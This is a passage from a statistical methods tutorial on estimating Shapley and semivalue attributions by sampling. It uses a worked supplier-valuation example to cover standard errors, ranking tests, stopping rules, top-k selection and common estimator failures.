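The buyer refits the surrogate h to the whole pilot, keeps it fixed, and draws ten independent batches of 400 coalitions. For each semivalue, a batch's estimate is the sum of the exact semivalue of h, the exact correction for the 102 fully evaluated coalitions, and the average of z_i(S) · [U(S) − h(S)] over the batch. None of the batches was used to fit h, so every estimate is unbiased. The Shapley estimates from each batch must add up to exactly 0.9, which gives a quick test of the program.

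Here are invented results for three suppliers, in thousandths:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier 7 | 43 | 18 | 57 | 36 | 67 | 31 | 48 | 27 | 53 | 40 | 42 | 14.8 |
| Supplier 12 | 53 | 40 | 27 | 34 | 42 | 43 | 30 | 42 | 25 | 34 | 37 | 8.6 |
| Supplier 31 | 31 | 16 | 42 | 31 | 47 | 32 | 39 | 17 | 39 | 36 | 33 | 10.1 |
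| 7 minus 12 | −10 | −22 | 30 | 2 | 25 | −12 | 18 | −15 | 28 | 6 | 5 | 19.4 |
| 7 minus 31 | 12 | 2 | 15 | 5 | 20 | −1 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

The estimate for supplier 7 is the mean, 0.042. Its standard error is the standard deviation across batches divided by the square root of the number of batches, 0.015/√10 ≈ 0.005, which is close to the forecast from the pilot. With only ten batches, the 95 percent confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 2.26 standard errors (from the t distribution), or about 0.031 to 0.053. About two or three of the 50 suppliers' intervals will miss the true value by chance. For all 50 intervals to hold at once with 95 percent probability, the multiplier has to be 4.8 instead of 2.26.

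Ten batches give only a rough standard error, and the true one could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the calculated value. In this design each estimate is a plain average over draws, so the buyer can get a steadier standard error from the spread of all 4,000 individual terms (or 2,000 pairs). Covert and Lee estimate the uncertainty of unbiased KernelSHAP in the same way, with a running calculation that needs no batches. Batches are necessary when the estimate isn't an average, as with a regression, and they help to detect some of the failures below.

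### When two players cannot be ranked

Supplier 7's estimate is 0.009 higher than supplier 31's. Both estimates come from the same coalitions, and their errors tend to move together. The standard deviation of the ten differences between the two estimates is 0.0065, which gives a standard error of 0.002. The difference of 0.009 is 4.4 times that, so supplier 7 is very probably worth more. Combining the suppliers' separate standard errors, about 0.005 and 0.003, as if the errors were independent would give 0.0057, which is too large to rank them.

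The errors of suppliers 7 and 12 move in opposite directions. Their difference of 0.005 has a standard error of 0.006, so the data don't show which of them is worth more. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the number of draws that would separate two players. Stated in batches and adapted to correlated errors, it is

K = (1.96 · SD of the differences / difference)² = (1.96 · 19.4/5)² ≈ 58.

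That means 48 more batches, or 19,200 more evaluations. Even then, if the true difference is 0.005, the chance of a significant result is only about 50 percent, because the estimate will fall below the true difference about half the time. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a margin, such as 10 percent, but that raises the chance only to about 54 percent. For an 80 percent chance, the buyer needs about 118 batches in total. The true difference may also be much smaller than 0.005 or have the opposite sign, so these figures are useful mainly for deciding whether to run more batches at all.

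Fifty suppliers make 1,225 pairs, so if all the suppliers were worth the same, a 5 percent test on every pair would falsely report about 61 differences. The comparison of 7 with 31 is convincing if the buyer chose that pair in advance. If it was the most striking of the 1,225, a ratio of 4.4 from ten batches isn't enough, although the same ratio would be enough if the standard error came from thousands of individual draws.

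Goldwasser and Hooker avoid most of this penalty by testing only the top of the ranking, which is usually what a user wants to know. They first test whether the player with the highest estimate really has the highest value, then whether the second has a higher value than everyone below it, and so on until a test fails. The tests account for the ranking having been chosen using the same estimates. In the most common case, the first test amounts to comparing the top two players at half the usual error rate. In the example, the first test fails because of supplier 12.

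In tests on neural network predictions for five data sets with 12 to 30 features, the error rates stayed within the chosen limits, but the method confirmed few ranks. On a credit data set with 20 features and a 5 percent error limit, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the predictions. Shapley explanations often list features in order, and much of that order may be sampling noise.

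### Stopping rules

The buyer fixed the number of batches in advance. Testing after every batch and stopping at the first significant difference is unreliable. If two players are equally valuable, testing at the 5 percent level after each of ten batches gives at least one false positive in about 19 percent of runs.

Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. One uses a sequential test, which remains valid however often the results are checked but requires stronger evidence. With KernelSHAP, it confirmed the top five features as a set on all five data sets, but almost never confirmed their order within the budget. The other method, StableSHAP, uses an ordinary test, and if two players fail it, discards both players' samples and draws new, larger ones. This only makes sense for estimators that sample each player separately, because with sample reuse it would mean discarding all the samples.

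Data valuation researchers often use the Gelman-Rubin statistic instead. They split a player's marginal contributions into C independent chains of s draws each, and calculate

R = √( (s−1)/s + B/(W · s) ),

where W is the average variance within a chain, and B is s times the variance of the chains' averages. A value close to 1 means that the chains agree. *Data-OOB* (2023) uses ten chains and stops when the largest R over all players falls below 1.05. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* uses the same threshold and checks it every 100 permutations. Kwon and Zou chose a far stricter 1.0005.

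*Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (Vats and Knudson, 2018) shows that R is approximately √(1 + C/E), where C is the number of chains and E is the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. A threshold of 1.1, the most common in a sample of 100 papers that cite the original method, therefore corresponds to only about five effective draws per chain, compared with about ten for 1.05 and about 1,000 for 1.0005.

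These figures apply to simulations whose successive draws depend on each other. The test is even weaker when coalitions are drawn independently, because B then equals W on average and R stays close to 1 however short the chains are. If the contributions are roughly normal, 50 players with ten chains and only 20 draws per chain all pass the 1.05 threshold in about nine runs out of ten. The standard error is then 7 percent of the standard deviation of one marginal contribution. For a player whose contributions average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.007, or 70 percent of the value.

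The statistic R compares chains only with each other, so it can miss an error they all share. If every chain cuts its orders short in the same way, all of them miss the same contributions, and R can still be close to 1. R also applies only to the average being tested. *Data-OOB* tests the simple average of contributions, which estimates the Shapley value, and then reweights the same draws for other semivalues. For the Banzhaf value with 50 players, this reweighting can double the standard error.

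A standard error is a better basis for stopping because the buyer can compare it with the differences that matter. One reasonable rule is to stop when the largest standard error is below a set fraction, say 5 percent, of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. In the example, the gap is perhaps 0.05, so the standard error would have to fall to 0.0025, which would take about four times as many evaluations.

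### Finding only the top k players

If the buyer wants to sign contracts with the five best suppliers, the estimate only has to separate those five from the other 45. The exact values and the order within each group don't matter. Most of the 225 pairs with one supplier from each group are easy to separate. The number of draws needed to separate two players is proportional to the variance of their difference divided by the square of the difference. In the game with three data sets, whose Shapley values are 19, 10 and 7, finding the best one means separating 19 from 10, while finding the best two means separating 10 from 7. If the variances were equal, finding the best one would take a ninth as many draws.

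The difficulty therefore depends on the gap between player k and the next one. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for random orders. By Hoeffding's inequality, (8/Δ²) · ln(2n/δ) orders are enough if worths lie between 0 and 1 and the gap is Δ. For 50 players, Δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 608,000 orders, or about 30 million evaluations, which is too many for the guarantee to be useful in planning this run. If two players are exactly tied at the boundary, no number of draws is enough, and the analyst has to accept either player.

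Kolpaczki and colleagues therefore allow an error ε in their 2025 work on identifying the top k players. A chosen player's value may be up to ε below that of the true k-th player, and an omitted player's value may be up to ε above it. Their basic method, CMCS (described under rank errors), compares all players on the same random coalition. Two extensions also concentrate the evaluations on players whose place in the top k is uncertain.

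Greedy CMCS begins with a warm-up in which every player gets the same number of draws. For every pair with one player inside the current top k and one outside, it then estimates the probability that the two are in the wrong order, using the average and variance of their past differences in marginal contribution. Pairs with a higher probability are more likely to be selected for the next round, where the method evaluates every selected player's marginal contribution to the same new coalition. CMCS@K instead samples only two players, the one inside the top k and the one outside whose confidence intervals overlap most.

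Reusing the shared coalition's worth for all players gave the largest improvement in the experiments. Concentrating on doubtful players then halved the remaining error at larger budgets. For the top three players, Greedy CMCS and CMCS@K were mostly about as good as KernelSHAP. Stratified SVARM beat them in games that retrain a random forest for each coalition, but not in games that explain single predictions.

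Methods that focus evaluations on the doubtful cases were most useful when the run had to continue until it met a guarantee. CMCS@K needed the fewest evaluations in nine of ten games. In a credit game with 20 features and over a million coalitions, it took 16,437 evaluations on average to find the top five, compared with 56,738 for plain CMCS. For the buyer's 50 suppliers, a 30-round warm-up, as Kolpaczki and colleagues used for CMCS@K, would take 1,530 evaluations and leave 3,470 for the doubtful cases. The resulting values would be less evenly accurate, which makes them a poor basis for dividing a payment.

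### Repeat a coalition or draw a new one?

If training is random, the buyer could train on each coalition several times and average the results. Suppose the surrogate's errors have variance σ² across coalitions, and the training noise has variance τ². If the T evaluations cover T/r coalitions, with r runs each, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

(r · σ² + τ²) / T.

For a fixed number of training runs, the variance is smallest when each coalition is evaluated once (r = 1), because averaging over more coalitions reduces both sampling error and training noise. If σ² and τ² are equal, evaluating each coalition twice makes the variance 1.5 times as large, and evaluating each ten times makes it 5.5 times as large.

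Running about 25 coalitions twice measures the noise, because half the average squared difference between the two runs estimates τ². If τ² accounts for most of the surrogate's error, a richer surrogate won't help much. Repetition is also useful at sizes 0, 1, 49 and 50, where there are no new coalitions to draw. The noise in the worth of supplier 7 alone enters its Shapley value with a weight of 1/50, and all ten batches share that noise, so the spread between batches doesn't include it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds an error of only 0.001 here, but it would be more serious with ten players.

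*Improving Cooperative Game Theory-based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning* (2021) supports spending extra effort on the smallest and largest coalitions. It bounds the error in Shapley values calculated from a mix of exact and model-predicted worths. Ignoring logarithmic factors, using exact worths for the empty and full coalitions reduces the bound by a factor of √n, and using them for sizes 1 and n − 1 as well reduces it by another factor of √n. With 50 players, √n is about 7. This is a worst-case bound, and independent noise partly cancels. The argument doesn't carry over to the Banzhaf value, which gives those coalitions almost no weight.

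### Common failures and how to recognize them

1. Some size classes get no samples. A table of counts by player and size shows this at once. If the buyer ran OFA-A on batches of 400, about half the players would appear in no sampled coalition of size 2. OFA treats the missing average as zero, which lowers that player's Shapley value by a fiftieth of the missing worth. If that worth is 0.5, the shift is 0.01, twice the standard error in the example. The 4,000 draws pooled together would leave only about one player in 800 without a coalition of size 2, so OFA is fine here as a single run.

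2. The regression is singular, which means that the sample doesn't determine all its coefficients. Some programs stop with an error message. Others return huge values of opposite signs, or a different answer for each solver. In a paired regression on the 50 players, each pair counts as one row, so at least 49 pairs are necessary, and a sample near that minimum gives very unstable estimates. A small penalty on large coefficients, known as ridge regression, always gives an answer, but it also pulls the estimates toward zero, so a stable result doesn't prove that the sample was large enough.

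3. One coalition with a very large weight dominates. The running estimate jumps at a single evaluation and then drifts back slowly. Before starting, one should calculate the largest possible factor z_i(S). With the mixed law it is 24 for the Shapley value and 4 for the Banzhaf value, so a surrogate error of 0.1 on one coalition moves a final estimate by at most 0.0006. Had the buyer drawn all coalitions equally often, the factor for a coalition of two would be about 460 billion. The run would almost certainly contain no such coalition, and the estimates would look stable and be wrong.

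4. Pairing raises the error. The estimates remain unbiased, so nothing looks wrong in the results themselves. The sign is a negative average product of the errors on a coalition and its complement. Another check is to calculate the standard error of the pilot estimate as if the coalitions in each pair were independent draws. If this is smaller than the standard error from the pairs, pairing is hurting.

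5. The surrogate overfits. It predicts the coalitions in its own sample far better than new ones. The batches provide new coalitions, so the buyer can compare the average squared error there with the error on the pilot. If the surrogate's errors on the batches vary as much as the raw worths do, it is useless, and subtracting a constant would work as well. The correction on fresh coalitions keeps the result unbiased. Without it, as Rundel and colleagues note, estimates taken directly from a tree surrogate need not reach the true values even after one has evaluated every coalition.

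6. The batches agree on a biased answer. The standard error is small, and nothing in the spread between batches gives the problem away. Truncated orders, empty size classes and ridge penalties can all cause it. So can replacing U with a trained predictor. *Shapley Context Pruning* shows that a predictor whose error is at most ε on every coalition can shift each Shapley value by up to 2ε, whatever the number of samples. Two players can therefore swap places if their values differ by less than 4ε.

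A useful test for the sixth failure compares the average of the ten batch estimates with a single estimate from all the evaluations. The bias of a regression typically shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the average of ten batches has about ten times the bias of the pooled estimate. If the two differ by more than sampling error would explain, the pooled estimate is better, though it may still be biased. Bias is seldom a serious problem for KernelSHAP. Covert and Lee ran it 250 times on one prediction from census data and found that nearly all of its error was variance.

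Errors that don't shrink as the sample grows need a different test. The buyer can run the whole program on an invented sum-of-unanimity game with 50 players, whose exact values have a closed form, using the same budget and the same ten batches. If the true errors are much larger than the reported standard errors, something is wrong with the method or the program. The invented game's worths should rise quickly and then level off, as in the real game, because an easy game can hide the problem. This test needs no training runs, so it is worth doing before the first of the 5,000.
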